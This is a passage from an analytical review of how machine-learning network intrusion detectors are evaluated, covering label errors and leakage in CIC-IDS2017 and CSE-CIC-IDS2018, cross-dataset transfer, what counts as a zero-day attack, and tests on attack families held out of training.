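Lanvin and colleagues also found duplicated packets and many unlabelled port scans, according to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* by Pekar and Jozsa (2024). On the Thursday of the recording, the number of attack flows rises from 222 in Engelen's version to 64,407 in Lanvin's, almost entirely because of those scans. Pekar and Jozsa found that duplicates made up between 3.6% and 6.1% of each day's packets from Tuesday to Friday. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, by Liu, Engelen and colleagues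 (2022), reports many more errors in both CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Campos's corrected data come from that work.

Published results disagree about how much the corrections matter. *Network Intrusion Detection*, a 2022 paper by Rosay and colleagues, rebuilt the flows with a new exporter and reported significant improvements for every algorithm tested. Engelen and colleagues, using a random 75/25 split, got an average F1 of 0.99 both before and after their corrections, but the scores for some small classes changed a lot. The botnet class, for example, rose from 0.60 to 0.99.

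Pekar and Jozsa compared five versions of the dataset by training and testing a random forest on each day separately. Binary F1 for Tuesday rose from 0.87 on the original data to above 0.99 on the other versions, but they saw little improvement on the other days and could not confirm the large gains reported in earlier papers. They warn that high scores can hide flaws in the data, because a model can learn patterns in badly measured flows as easily as in well measured ones.

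Correction raises scores partly by making the test easier. An empty connection from an infected machine looks much like any other failed connection. Engelen and colleagues counted these flows as benign in their tests, which removes the most confusing examples from the attack classes. This is reasonable because their detector classifies each flow separately, but an operator might still want an alert about a machine that keeps trying to reach a botnet's control server.

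There is also no single correct way to build flows. Engelen's repaired exporter follows the TCP rules more closely, but Pekar and Jozsa point out that commercial exporters typically end a flow at the first FIN or reset packet. They also found flows in the repaired versions with more than 100 such packets, because the exporter keeps updating a flow after marking it as finished. A detector should probably train on flows from the same kind of exporter it will rely on in deployment, even if that exporter handles TCP crudely.

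### Moving to another network

Stricter splits and better labels don't show how a detector will perform on another network. In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022) argue that a test on one dataset only shows that a detector works on that network against those attacks. The usual test trains and tests on benign and malicious traffic from the same network. They propose mixing datasets, for example by keeping one network's benign traffic but testing on attacks from another.

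Their framework, XeNIDS, does this for flow records from six datasets. For example, an organisation with plenty of its own benign traffic but few recorded attacks can use it to test its detector on a small sample of borrowed attacks and, if the detector misses them, add more to the training data. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti report a large improvement when they trained and tested on attacks from several networks.

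The method assumes that an attack behaves the same way on every network. But Goldschmidt and Chudá expect the same attack with the same parameters to produce different traffic on different networks, although a flood involves heavy traffic on all of them. Mixing datasets also creates a new shortcut. If all the benign flows come from one network and some of the attacks from another, a detector can identify those attacks by typical delays or by how each exporter fills in its records. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti recognize that inconsistent flow formats can make the results unreliable, and they give guidelines for reducing the problem. Campos notes that their baseline test split flows at random, and if the mixed tests did too, part of the improvement came from leakage, because the detector trained on the same runs it was tested on.

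Campos trained models on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then did the reverse, so both the benign traffic and the attacks changed between training and testing. The two datasets share their features and most of their attack tools but come from different networks. The table gives F1 scores, including those for AdaBoost, another method that combines many simple models.

| Training → test | Task | Random forest | AdaBoost | XGBoost |
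| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 → 2018 | Binary | 0.776 | 0.517 | 0.381 |
| 2018 → 2017 | Binary | 0.459 | 0.430 | 0.274 |
| 2017 → 2018 | Multiclass | 0.376 | 0.180 | 0.392 |
| 2018 → 2017 | Multiclass | 0.759 | 0.479 | 0.813 |

XGBoost's F1 score of 0.813 is misleading. Its balanced accuracy in that test was only 0.286, and the F1 is probably high because about 80% of the flows in CIC-IDS2017 are benign.

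Much of the difference in binary precision between the two directions of transfer comes from the mix of flows in the test data. Campos points to the random forest's precision, which makes transfer look much better in one direction. It was 0.897 when the model trained on the 2017 data and tested on the 2018 data, and 0.538 in the reverse direction. Attacks make up 58% of the 2018 test data, after Campos discarded most of its benign flows, but only 20% of the 2017 data. The false-positive rates implied by the metrics are similar, at about 11% when training on the 2017 data and 8.5% when training on the 2018 data, and either would produce more false alarms than an analyst could handle. The detection rates do differ, at 68% and 40% respectively.

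*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop. With 70/30 splits, a random forest had an accuracy of 95.1% on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on TON_IoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. Its accuracy fell to 38.1% when it was trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT, and to 39.5% in the other direction.

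The features changed along with the network, because the two datasets have only seven in common. Hossain and colleagues used all available features for tests within each dataset, but only those seven for tests across datasets. They acknowledge that the smaller feature set may explain part of the drop, but they don't report a same-dataset test with the seven features, which would have shown how much.

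Their best cross-dataset result was no better than flagging every flow as an attack. Logistic regression, a simple linear model, reached 77.8% accuracy and 99.8% recall on TON_IoT after training on UNSW-NB15. Attacks make up about 78% of the TON_IoT test flows, and the reported precision implies that the model flagged nearly all the benign flows too.

### Leakage, bad labels or a new network?

A developer who sees a score fall needs to know the cause, because bad labels stay wrong under a stricter split, and correcting them won't prepare a detector for a new network. The next table gives binary F1 scores and separates the effects of the split and the labels as far as published results on CIC-IDS2017 allow.

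| Version of the data | Same runs in training and testing | Whole runs held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.997 | 0.596 |
| Corrected | 0.98 to 1.00, depending on the day | 0.949 |

The range comes from Pekar and Jozsa's tests on Lanvin's version, and the other figures come from Campos. The two sources used different corrected releases and different models, so gaps of a few hundredths between their figures mean little.

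Correcting the data raises the score by 0.35 when whole runs are held out of training, but barely changes it when the same runs appear in both training and test data. On corrected data, holding out whole runs lowers the score by only about 0.05. Campos concludes that many near-perfect published results are largely artefacts of flawed evaluation, above all leakage. For CIC-IDS2017, the drop to 0.596 seems to require both the strict split and the uncorrected data.

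The port scans suggest how the two interact. In the original data, Friday's scans are labelled as attacks and Thursday's as benign. A random split puts scans from both days into training, so a detector can learn which ones to flag if the two days' scans differ in any detail. With Friday held out, the only port scans left in training are the roughly 64,000 labelled benign. This probably explains why Campos's multiclass model missed every flow of the merged infiltration class on the original data but caught most of them on the corrected release. The correction also gave the detector something to learn from by increasing the merged class from two runs to three.

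The effect of a new network is harder to isolate. A fair comparison would be between the transfer score and a held-out-run score on the same test data, because a random-split score includes leakage. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the random forest's binary F1 was 0.776 after training on the 2017 network and at best 0.767 after training on other runs from the 2018 network. At face value, the random forest did no worse when trained on a different network, but XGBoost's F1 fell from 0.580 to 0.381.

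But the two tests also differ in the attacks they leave out. The 2017 data contain most of the tools used in 2018, whereas holding out a run within the 2018 data can remove a tool from training altogether. The change of network may have lowered the random forest's score about as much as training on the right tools raised it. Both datasets were uncorrected, so label errors also affect the comparison. To measure the network's effect alone, a researcher would have to launch the same tools with the same settings on two networks, process both recordings with the same exporter, and test the detector on a new run from each.

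## Is a zero-day attack the same as an attack class missing from training?

A detector that works on new runs and new networks may still have been tested only on the kinds of attack in its training data. When researchers test it on other kinds, they often report the result as detection of "zero-day" attacks. In security, whether an attack is a zero-day depends on who knew about the software flaw it exploits, not on the detector's training data. A zero-day attack can therefore resemble attacks in the training data, and an attack that became public years ago can differ from all of them.

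### What makes an attack a zero-day?

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *zero day attack* as "an attack that exploits a previously unknown hardware, firmware, or software vulnerability". Researchers still have to decide who must be unaware of the vulnerability. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) count attacks that came before public disclosure, because outsiders can rarely find out when the vendor learned of a flaw. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google threat analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) instead count vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was available. If somebody publishes a flaw on Monday, attackers first use it on Wednesday and the vendor patches it on Friday, only the Google analysts would count it as a zero-day.

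None of these definitions refers to what the attack's traffic looks like. They also exclude many of the attacks in the benchmark datasets, because password guessing, port scanning and most floods don't need an undisclosed flaw. An attack that uses a new password-guessing tool therefore isn't a zero-day attack, even if its traffic is unlike anything in a detector's training data.

### How machine-learning papers use the term

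Many papers call an attack class a zero-day if it was left out of the training data. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) removes one attack class from the training data, keeps every class in the test data, and repeats this for each class. It calls its measure of how well the detector flags the missing class the "zero-day detection rate". The introduction motivates this test by describing zero-days in the security sense, as unknown vulnerabilities that hackers exploit, but the test measures detection of classes missing from training.

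Other papers count altered versions of known attacks as zero-days. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) reviews several examples. One project used decoy devices to record denial-of-service traffic and trained classifiers that better handled new variations in the payload, the content packets carry. Another study reported high detection rates on simulated zero-days. A detector can do well on such tests by recognizing what the variants share with the originals.

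The broadest use of "zero-day" covers anything anomalous, even a port scan from a well-known tool. Sarhan and colleagues describe a study in which Hindy and others trained an autoencoder on benign traffic alone and treated the attacks in two public datasets as zero-days. The reported detection accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 was 75% to 98%.

### Unknown flaws and unfamiliar traffic

Whether anybody knew about the vulnerability is a separate question from whether the detector was trained on similar traffic. The table gives an invented example for each combination.

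| | Familiar traffic | Unfamiliar traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known vulnerability, or none** | An intruder runs a published Heartbleed exploit, and the training data include Heartbleed | An intruder enters through a published flaw and hides stolen data in requests for website addresses, which no training example resembles |
| **Undisclosed vulnerability** | An intruder enters through an undisclosed flaw in a remote-access server, then scans the network with a common tool | An undisclosed flaw lets one malformed message stop a factory controller, using a protocol missing from the training data |

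An attack changes rows when somebody discloses the flaw it exploits. Its packets stay the same, so a flow-based detector can't detect the change. Disclosure lets defenders write signatures, install patches and label training examples. The attack's column depends on the particular detector, including its training data and features.

A supervised classifier will probably catch an attack that resembles known attacks and miss one that resembles benign traffic, so an attack that looks familiar isn't always easy to detect.

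The usual tests sample only the top row, because researchers stage attacks with tools and exploits that they already have.

| Test | Vulnerability | Traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same attack classes in training and testing | Known, or none | Mostly familiar |
| One class held out | Known, or none | Unfamiliar, unless another class resembles it |
| Altered versions of known attacks | Known, or none | Familiar or somewhat unfamiliar, depending on the changes |
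| Training on benign traffic alone | Known, or none | Unfamiliar, unless the attack resembles benign traffic |

Tests on a held-out attack class can still be relevant to zero-days. If a detector catches unfamiliar traffic from a known exploit, it should do equally well on the same traffic from an undisclosed one. But to base a claim about zero-days on these tests, a researcher would also need to know how often real zero-day attacks produce unfamiliar traffic.

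### Evidence from recorded zero-days

Jibunoh and colleagues looked for an answer in records of real incidents. They collected 42 records, covering four years, from vulnerability databases and security companies' reports. About 17% of these involved hardware flaws and the rest software. They added 380 records from Google Project Zero, a team that tracks exploited zero-days, and 892 from a Czech-hosted database maintained by the company Cybersecurity Help. After removing overlaps, they had 937 records.

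They report that about 71% of the vulnerabilities were memory corruption, which lets an attacker change a program's memory in ways its developers didn't intend. They present this as a figure for all the datasets, but it matches Project Zero's list, where 268 of 380 records have that label. The share also depends on who compiles the list. Charrier and colleagues attribute only about 35% of the 90 zero-days they tracked in 2025 to memory corruption. Nearly half of these affected business software and equipment, where attackers often used simpler flaws such as command injection.

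The paper's main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a widely used library for recording events in log files. If a web server used Log4j to log the name of each visitor's browser, an attacker could send specially written text in place of that name. When Log4j processed the text, it would look up an address the attacker had chosen, which could lead the server to load and run the attacker's code. Jibunoh and colleagues point out that running code on somebody else's machine is an old goal. The new part was the discovery that a logging library allowed it.

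They conclude that zero-day attacks exploit new vulnerabilities but mostly follow familiar patterns, so a detector built to find novel behaviour has the wrong target. They recommend putting more effort into finding vulnerabilities before attackers do.

Log4Shell is hard to place in the table because it could be familiar to one detector and unfamiliar to another. The first request could look like any other web request in a flow record, which omits the text that triggers the flaw. The lookup the server then makes might stand out if that server rarely contacts outside machines, but only if the detector's features include which machine started the connection or where it went.

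Jibunoh and colleagues also observe that the flaw existed for more than eight years and that no reported machine-learning detector detected it. This test is unfair because a flaw that nobody exploits produces no attack traffic for a detector to find. A fair test would check whether detectors missed attacks that used the flaw before its disclosure, but the paper doesn't examine any such traffic.

### How much follows from the choice of sources?

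The paper's finding that all documented zero-days exploit vulnerabilities was partly unavoidable. Project Zero and the Czech-hosted database list exploited vulnerabilities, so an attack that used new behaviour without exploiting a flaw could not have appeared in them. Jibunoh and colleagues gathered their own 42 incidents more broadly, but many of their sources were also vulnerability databases. The finding therefore adds little to the definition of a zero-day.

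The claim that the behaviour is usually familiar is empirical, but the evidence for it is thin. The two large databases record details such as the product, the type of flaw and the patch date, but no network traffic. A memory-corruption flaw might be exploitable through a document, a web page or a single packet, so we can't tell from the type of flaw what a detector would have to recognize. Jibunoh and colleagues used descriptions of their own incidents to judge which part of each attack was new. Those judgments are reasonable evidence about attackers' methods but weak evidence about flow records.

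They also write that most zero-day attacks follow familiar attack patterns, which would help a classifier trained on those patterns. But they write that several well-known zero-day attacks often look statistically normal, which would make them hard for any traffic-based detector to catch.

The zero-days Bilge and Dumitras identified provide some indirect support for the second claim. At least 13 of the 18 vulnerabilities were in software that opens documents, pictures, audio or video. An attacker could send the exploit inside such a file, and the flow record would look much like that of any other download. They searched for malicious files on Windows machines and tended to miss web attacks, so their sample probably overstates how common such zero-days are.

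Jibunoh and colleagues write that vendors patched "47.7% (63 out of 344)" of vulnerabilities within seven days of disclosure, but 63 out of 344 is 18.3%, and 47.7% would be 164. The count is probably the error, since they report a median of nine days for what they call the zero-day window.

This error matters less than what they infer from the patching times. Their average window is 34.2 days, compared with the roughly 320 days they attribute to Bilge and Dumitras, and they take the gap as a sign that most detections were of anomalous behaviour rather than unknown vulnerabilities. But their figure comes from patch timelines, whereas Bilge and Dumitras measured how long attackers used a flaw before its disclosure, and neither figure shows how the attacks were detected.

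### Catching the intruder after the break-in

Supporters of behavioural detection can accept that a zero-day is new because of the vulnerability it exploits. An intruder who gets in through an undisclosed flaw usually still has to take further steps, such as scanning for other machines, guessing passwords or copying files out. If those steps resemble known attacks, a detector may catch them without recognizing the exploit.

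Charrier and colleagues describe a case where this might have helped. By 9 August 2025, attackers had begun exploiting one or two undisclosed flaws in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of business programs, weeks before a patch was available. In late September, Google began tracking a wave of emails to executives from senders who claimed to have stolen data from these systems. If the intruders moved large amounts of data, defenders had weeks to notice the transfers.

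By this argument, ordinary tests on known attacks are more relevant to zero-days than the so-called zero-day tests, which leave an attack class out of training. A company worried about an intruder scanning its network after a zero-day break-in should ask how well the detector catches scans, preferably in runs and on networks missing from its training data. It should also check where the detector collects traffic, because a sensor at the edge of the network won't record a scan between two internal machines.

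Late detection can't prevent damage that the exploit causes immediately, and it may miss a patient intruder who copies files slowly or imitates a routine backup. A detector that catches the scan has detected only the scan, not the exploit. Its developers could fairly claim that it helps against zero-day intrusions, but they would need evidence from realistic intrusions to estimate how often.

### Old signatures against new attacks

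Papers on learned detectors often assume that signatures can't catch zero-days at all. *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks* (Holm, 2014) tested this by running 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official rule set. Of these attacks, 183 were newer than the rules, and the rule writers could have known about the other 173.

| Attacks | Number | Average detection rate |
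| --- | --- | --- |
| Known when the rules came out | 173 | 54% |
| Newer than the rules | 183 | 17% |

Old rules can detect new attacks because new exploits reuse parts of old ones. For example, a new exploit may request a file that attackers often target, or include a common form of padding, a long run of instructions that do nothing. Holm's more conservative estimate of 8.2% also accounts for how easily attackers could evade the successful rules and how prone the rules were to false alarms.

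Rule writers have noticed the same effect. In *Re: Zero day attack protection* (Esler, 2013), a message to the Snort mailing list, an employee of the company behind Snort wrote that its rule writers "quite often" found that an existing rule already covered a new vulnerability. They called this "prior coverage" and added a reference for the new vulnerability to the old rule.

Holm's design is closer to a real zero-day test than holding out a class is, because the rule writers could not have known about the newer attacks. Researchers could test a learned detector similarly by training it only on data from before a given date and then running exploits that became public later. To compare the result with Snort's 17%, they would have to count each attack once, as Holm did, instead of reporting a share of flows.

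### Can any model be a zero-day detector?

Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, argue that "there is no such thing as a 0-day detector". They regard a trained model as a kind of signature that gives weights to a fixed set of features instead of requiring an exact match. If "new" means only that an attacker has just created the file or payload, the model will detect many new attacks, because most are variations on old ones. But they say that no model will detect an attack that is unknown to it "in all senses", for example because its payload has a feature that the model doesn't use.

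The first half of this argument fits Holm's results, where even strict signatures caught some newer attacks. The second half is too strong, because a model can ignore one feature of an attack and still detect the attack through others. For instance, a new payload might arrive in an unusually long connection, and a detector trained on benign traffic could flag the length. The argument does hold when an attack differs from benign traffic only in ways that the model's features leave out. Flow records, for example, don't include the text that triggers Log4Shell, so more training data wouldn't help a detector that reads only those records unless its developers also changed the features.

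### How long do zero-days stay hidden?

Bilge and Dumitras worked at Symantec, which had records of the programs downloaded on 11 million real computers. They started with vulnerabilities that were already public, found malicious files that exploited them, and searched the download records for the first appearance of each file. If a file appeared before the vulnerability it exploited was disclosed, they counted that vulnerability as a zero-day.

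Bilge and Dumitras found 18 zero-day vulnerabilities from 2008 to 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as zero-days. Attackers had used them for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a median of about eight months and a range from 19 days to 30 months. Some of these durations are underestimates, because an attack could have begun before the records did. The method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported, and it couldn't include flaws that were still secret. Sarhan and colleagues cite the 312 days as the time it takes to collect the full set of indicators for an attack, but Bilge and Dumitras did not measure that.

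Fifteen of the 18 vulnerabilities affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Most recorded attacks on a vulnerability that was once a zero-day may therefore have happened after its disclosure, and a dataset can contain thousands of these later attacks without including any zero-day attacks.

The longer an attack goes undiscovered, the more likely it also is that the intruder's traffic will end up among the benign training examples. Most of these attacks affect few computers, so this is probably rare on any one network, but the risk is higher for the organisations that such attackers target.

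### Does AI make zero-days more common?

AI systems are now finding many vulnerabilities. Jibunoh and colleagues cite Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the vulnerabilities AI discovers can let an attacker run code remotely.

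A newly found flaw becomes a zero-day attack only if somebody exploits it before defenders deal with it. When researchers find and report a flaw first, they remove a possible zero-day. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) takes its figure from the security company VulnCheck. The figure probably reflects mostly flaws that researchers reported, because attackers have no reason to announce that they used AI to find one.

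The clearest change in the counts so far is in attacks on flaws already public. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's analysts attribute the increase to the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare a patched program with the old version and work out what the patch fixed. Faster exploitation leaves defenders less time to install patches and write signatures, but these attacks still belong in the table's top row.

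The number of hidden zero-days may have grown more than these counts have, since they include only attacks that somebody has detected. If the average of 312 days still holds, many zero-days that attackers began using in mid-2026 won't become public until 2027. Better AI tools for defenders could shorten that delay, so a rise in the count next year could mean more zero-day attacks, faster discovery, or both.

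## How well do detectors catch attack families left out of training?

A public dataset contains only attacks that its makers knew about, but a researcher can leave some of them out of training and then test the detector on them. The usual method is the held-out family test, which some papers call leave-one-attack-family-out. The held-out family is new only to the detector, so a good score doesn't prove that the detector catches zero-day attacks. But if a detector misses ordinary port scans because its training data had none, there is little reason to trust it with attacks nobody has recorded.

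### How the test works

Zaro's version of the test, with port scans as the hidden family, goes as follows.

1. Group the attack labels into families and choose one to hide.
2. Train the detector on benign flows and the other families, with no port scans.
3. Score benign flows set aside for the purpose, and put the threshold where 1% of them would trigger an alert.
4. Score the port scans. The share at or above the threshold is the detection rate for that unseen family.
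5. Put the port scans back, hide the next family and train a new detector from scratch.
6. Average the detection rates over the families.

The network, flow exporter, features and benign traffic stay the same throughout, so a low score can't be due to a change of network, as it could in the transfer tests between datasets. The set of attacks in training changes, and so does the amount of attack data. For example, leaving out denial of service removes 15,000 of about 40,800 attack flows. Leaving out a whole family is also a stricter test than holding out runs. When Campos held out runs, this sometimes removed a tool from training, but other tools from the same family remained.

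Splitting flows at random does less harm when an attack family is left out of training than in a test on known attacks, because none of that family's flows can end up in the training set. Benign flows from one session can still appear in both the training and test sets, which makes the false-positive rate look steadier than it would be on new traffic.

### Robust to altered attacks, weak on new families

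Zaro originally planned to use altered copies of known attacks as artificial zero-days, and to use the held-out families only to confirm that the copies behaved like new attacks. The copies behaved differently, and this mismatch became the subject of the study.

The study compares four binary detectors on a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017: a random forest, XGBoost, a small convolutional network (1D-CNN) and an FT-Transformer, a transformer that treats each feature of a flow as a separate token. Zaro trained each detector with five random seeds, which changed the split, the sampled flows and the models' starting values, and set every threshold to target a 1% false-positive rate.

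The robustness score is the lowest detection rate under any of the attacks tried at budgets up to 0.2. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features. For the neural detectors, the lowest rates came from SimBA, a black-box search that changes one feature at a time and keeps each change that lowers the detector's score.

| Detector | Known attacks | Known attacks, altered | Unseen families, average | Gap between the last two, in points |
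| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% | 23.5 |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% | 59.5 |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% | 65.0 |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% | 71.8 |

Every detector, with every seed, caught a larger share of altered flows than of flows from unseen families. An altered flow stays close to the original, in a region where the training data contains many attacks, but a new family may lie where the training data contains only benign flows or none at all. Mixing known attacks doesn't reproduce the difficulty of a new family. Zaro also averaged pairs of flows from different families, and the detectors caught 71% to 95% of these hybrids, again well above their rates on unseen families.

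The size of the gap depends on the budget, however. At a budget of 0.5, SimBA cut the 1D-CNN's detection rate to 18.7%, below its 25.8% on unseen families. So robustness overstates the detection of new families only when the alterations are modest. Because the robustness figure can be above or below the detection rate on new families depending on the budget the tester chooses, it is not an estimate of that rate. This supports Zaro's main point that the two numbers measure different things.

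### The results by family

| Hidden family | Test flows per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denial of service (DoS) | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service (DDoS) | 5,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
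| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attack | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |

A company using one of the neural detectors would miss nearly all password guessing if its training data contained none, but it would catch all DDoS attacks even if DDoS were left out of training.

Some of these averages are far from the result of any single run. The random forest averaged 48.1% on unseen port scans, but it caught 81% to 85% of them with two of the seeds and 23% to 26% with the other three. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. This is probably because flows from one attack run are so similar that they get nearly the same score, so a small change in the model moves most of the family across the threshold. An operator who trains one detector can't tell which of these outcomes they will get until the attack arrives.

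If a detector tends to catch or miss all the flows in a family together, thousands of port-scan flows add little more evidence than a few dozen would, and the effective sample is six families. The average detection rate then depends heavily on how the researcher weights the families. XGBoost detects 40.2% of unseen attacks when every family counts equally, 53.0% when only the four large families count, and 70.0% when every flow counts equally. Zaro draws no conclusions about either botnets or web attacks because there were so few test flows.

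The results also depend on how attacks are grouped into families. Without DDoS, XGBoost's average falls to 28.2% and the FT-Transformer's to 7.4%. Treating DoS and DDoS as one family and leaving both out of training might well have made detection of DDoS much lower, because the detectors would have trained on no floods from either.

### Does robustness at least rank the detectors?

There is only weak evidence that more robust detectors are also better at catching new attack families. If they were, a robustness score that is too high could still be useful. The tree ensembles do better than the neural networks on both measures, but within each pair, robustness doesn't predict which detector catches more unseen attacks. XGBoost and the random forest are equally robust to one decimal place, yet XGBoost's detection rate on unseen attacks is about half the random forest's. The FT-Transformer is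 more robust than the 1D-CNN but slightly worse on unseen families.

Zaro reports a Spearman rank correlation of 0.60 over the four detectors. Spearman's coefficient is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, −1 when one reverses the other, and is calculated from the difference d between each detector's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

With four detectors, the coefficient is 0.60 when each detector's position differs by one place between the two rankings, which means that XGBoost ranked just above the forest on robustness. Swapping those two would have raised the coefficient to 0.80, even though the difference between them is too small to appear in the published percentages.

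The reported one-sided p-value is 0.21. There are 24 ways to order four detectors, and five of them agree with the ranking on unseen families at least as well as the observed order does, which gives 5/24. Counting equally strong disagreement as well would double the value to 0.42. Even perfect agreement would have given a one-sided p-value of about 0.04. Four detectors are too few to establish whether robustness predicts the ranking on unseen families, so Zaro claims only the coarse split between trees and neural networks.

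### Could the gap come from the way Zaro measured it?

A weak attack would make the robustness scores too high and so widen the gap. The exact search described earlier nearly rules this out for the tree ensembles, because it proved that almost none of the sampled flows could evade them at a budget of 0.2. The neural detectors have no such guarantee, so a better attack might lower their scores, but it would have to lower them by some 65 to 72 points to close the gap.

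A second possible problem is that the attack flows may be unrealistic, because the attacks altered features and not packets. Zaro checked eight arithmetic rules that CICFlowMeter's features should obey, including the byte-rate rule described earlier. Depending on the method and budget, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke at least one. Zaro then repeated the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. The robustness scores became 99.8% for both tree ensembles, 94.3% for the 1D-CNN and 93.2% for the FT-Transformer, and the gaps ranged from 24 to 70 points. The original result therefore doesn't depend on broken arithmetic, although a flow that obeys the rules may still be impossible to produce with real packets.

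A third check split the data by time instead of at random. For benign traffic and each attack family, the earliest 70% of flows went into training and the latest 30% into the test. Zaro did not run the FT-Transformer on this split.

| Detector | Known attacks | Altered attacks | Unseen families | Benign flows flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 99.5% | 98.5% | 69.6% | 1.6% |
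| XGBoost | 99.8% | 98.2% | 37.2% | 1.4% |
| 1D-CNN | 96.2% | 80.3% | 18.2% | 1.6% |

Detection of unseen families fell even though the detectors flagged more benign traffic than intended. The last column also matters when choosing a threshold, because on 10 million benign flows a day, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.6% means 60,000 more false alerts. This rise happened within the same five-day recording. The split is still fairly lenient, since the start of an attack run can be in the training set and its end in the test set.

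Zaro also ran three of the detectors on a corrected release of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three seeds. Known-attack detection was again at least 99.9% and robustness at least 96.3%. The table shows how well the detectors caught each hidden family.

| Hidden family | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoS | 99.9% | 99.3% | 6.0% |
| DDoS | 100.0% | 94.3% | 40.6% |
| Port scan | 44.5% | 17.9% | 11.2% |
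| Password guessing | 100.0% | 100.0% | 7.3% |
| Botnet | 100.0% | 99.9% | 67.0% |
| Web attack | 55.7% | 14.5% | 38.8% |
| Average | 83.3% | 71.0% | 28.5% |

The gap shrank to 16.5 points for the forest and 28.1 for XGBoost but was 67.9 for the 1D-CNN. The gap has the same direction in both datasets, but the detection rates differ. XGBoost caught 4.2% of unseen password guessing in the 2017 data and all of it in the 2018 data, so neither result shows that unseen password guessing is hard or easy to detect in general. The two datasets also come from the same laboratory tradition and share many attack tools, so their agreement is weak evidence about traffic on a working network.

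Zaro tested no defences, but suggests that adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered attacks, could raise the robustness scores. To improve detection of unseen families, Zaro instead suggests open-set methods and domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to data unlike its training data. *ThreatFormer-IDS* (Nayak, 2026) used adversarial training on a transformer for the TON_IoT dataset. At a 1% false-positive rate, the model caught 91.0% of attack flows overall and 78.3% in a test with held-out families. This drop is much smaller than that of Zaro's FT-Transformer, but Nayak's model also takes sequences of flows as input, learns partly from unlabelled data and was tested on a different dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

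### Benign-only detectors and a simple option to reject

In Zaro's tests, detectors trained without attacks did worse on new families, on average, than those trained with attacks, even though training without attacks avoids a bias towards known ones. At the 1% false-positive rate, the isolation forest caught 10.5% of attack flows per family and the autoencoder 4.6%.

This is because benign traffic includes many odd but harmless flows. An attack has to look stranger than 99% of benign traffic to raise an alert at this threshold, and a flood of ordinary-looking web requests doesn't. The isolation forest caught none of the DDoS flows, while all four supervised detectors caught every one without having trained on DDoS. But the isolation forest caught 61.0% of port scans, more than the random forest's average of 48.1%, so the supervised detectors were not better on every family.

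Zaro also tried a simple way for a classifier to reject unfamiliar flows. The tree ensembles learned each known family as a separate class and raised an alert when they predicted an attack class, or predicted benign with low confidence. Average detection of unseen families fell from 76.2% to 67.0% for the forest and rose from 40.2% to 52.7% for XGBoost. Nearly all of XGBoost's gain came from botnets, where detection rose from 20.6% to 89.9% on only 221 test flows per seed. Detection of port scans stayed below 28% for both models. These results don't show how well more specialised methods for rejecting unknown inputs would do.

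### An AUROC of 0.949 with 10% detection

XGBoost's AUROC on unseen port scans was 0.949, but it caught only 10% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. An AUROC of 0.949 means that a random port scan scores higher than a random benign flow 94.9% of the time. To trigger an alert at the 1% false-positive rate, a port scan has to score higher than 99% of benign flows.

The two figures together show roughly where the missed port scans lie. Suppose the 10% that XGBoost caught outscore 99.5% of benign flows on average. The other 90% must then outscore a share a of benign flows such that

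0.1 × 0.995 + 0.9 × a = 0.949

which gives a = 0.944. On average, about 5.6% of benign flows score higher than a missed port scan. If all the missed scans had the same score, an operator with 10 million benign flows a day would have to accept about 560,000 false alerts to catch them, instead of 100,000.

In the extreme case, every attack flow scores just below the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, so the detector catches none of them but has an AUROC of 0.99. Some of Zaro's results come close to this. The autoencoder, for example, had an AUROC of 0.951 on web attacks but caught none of them.

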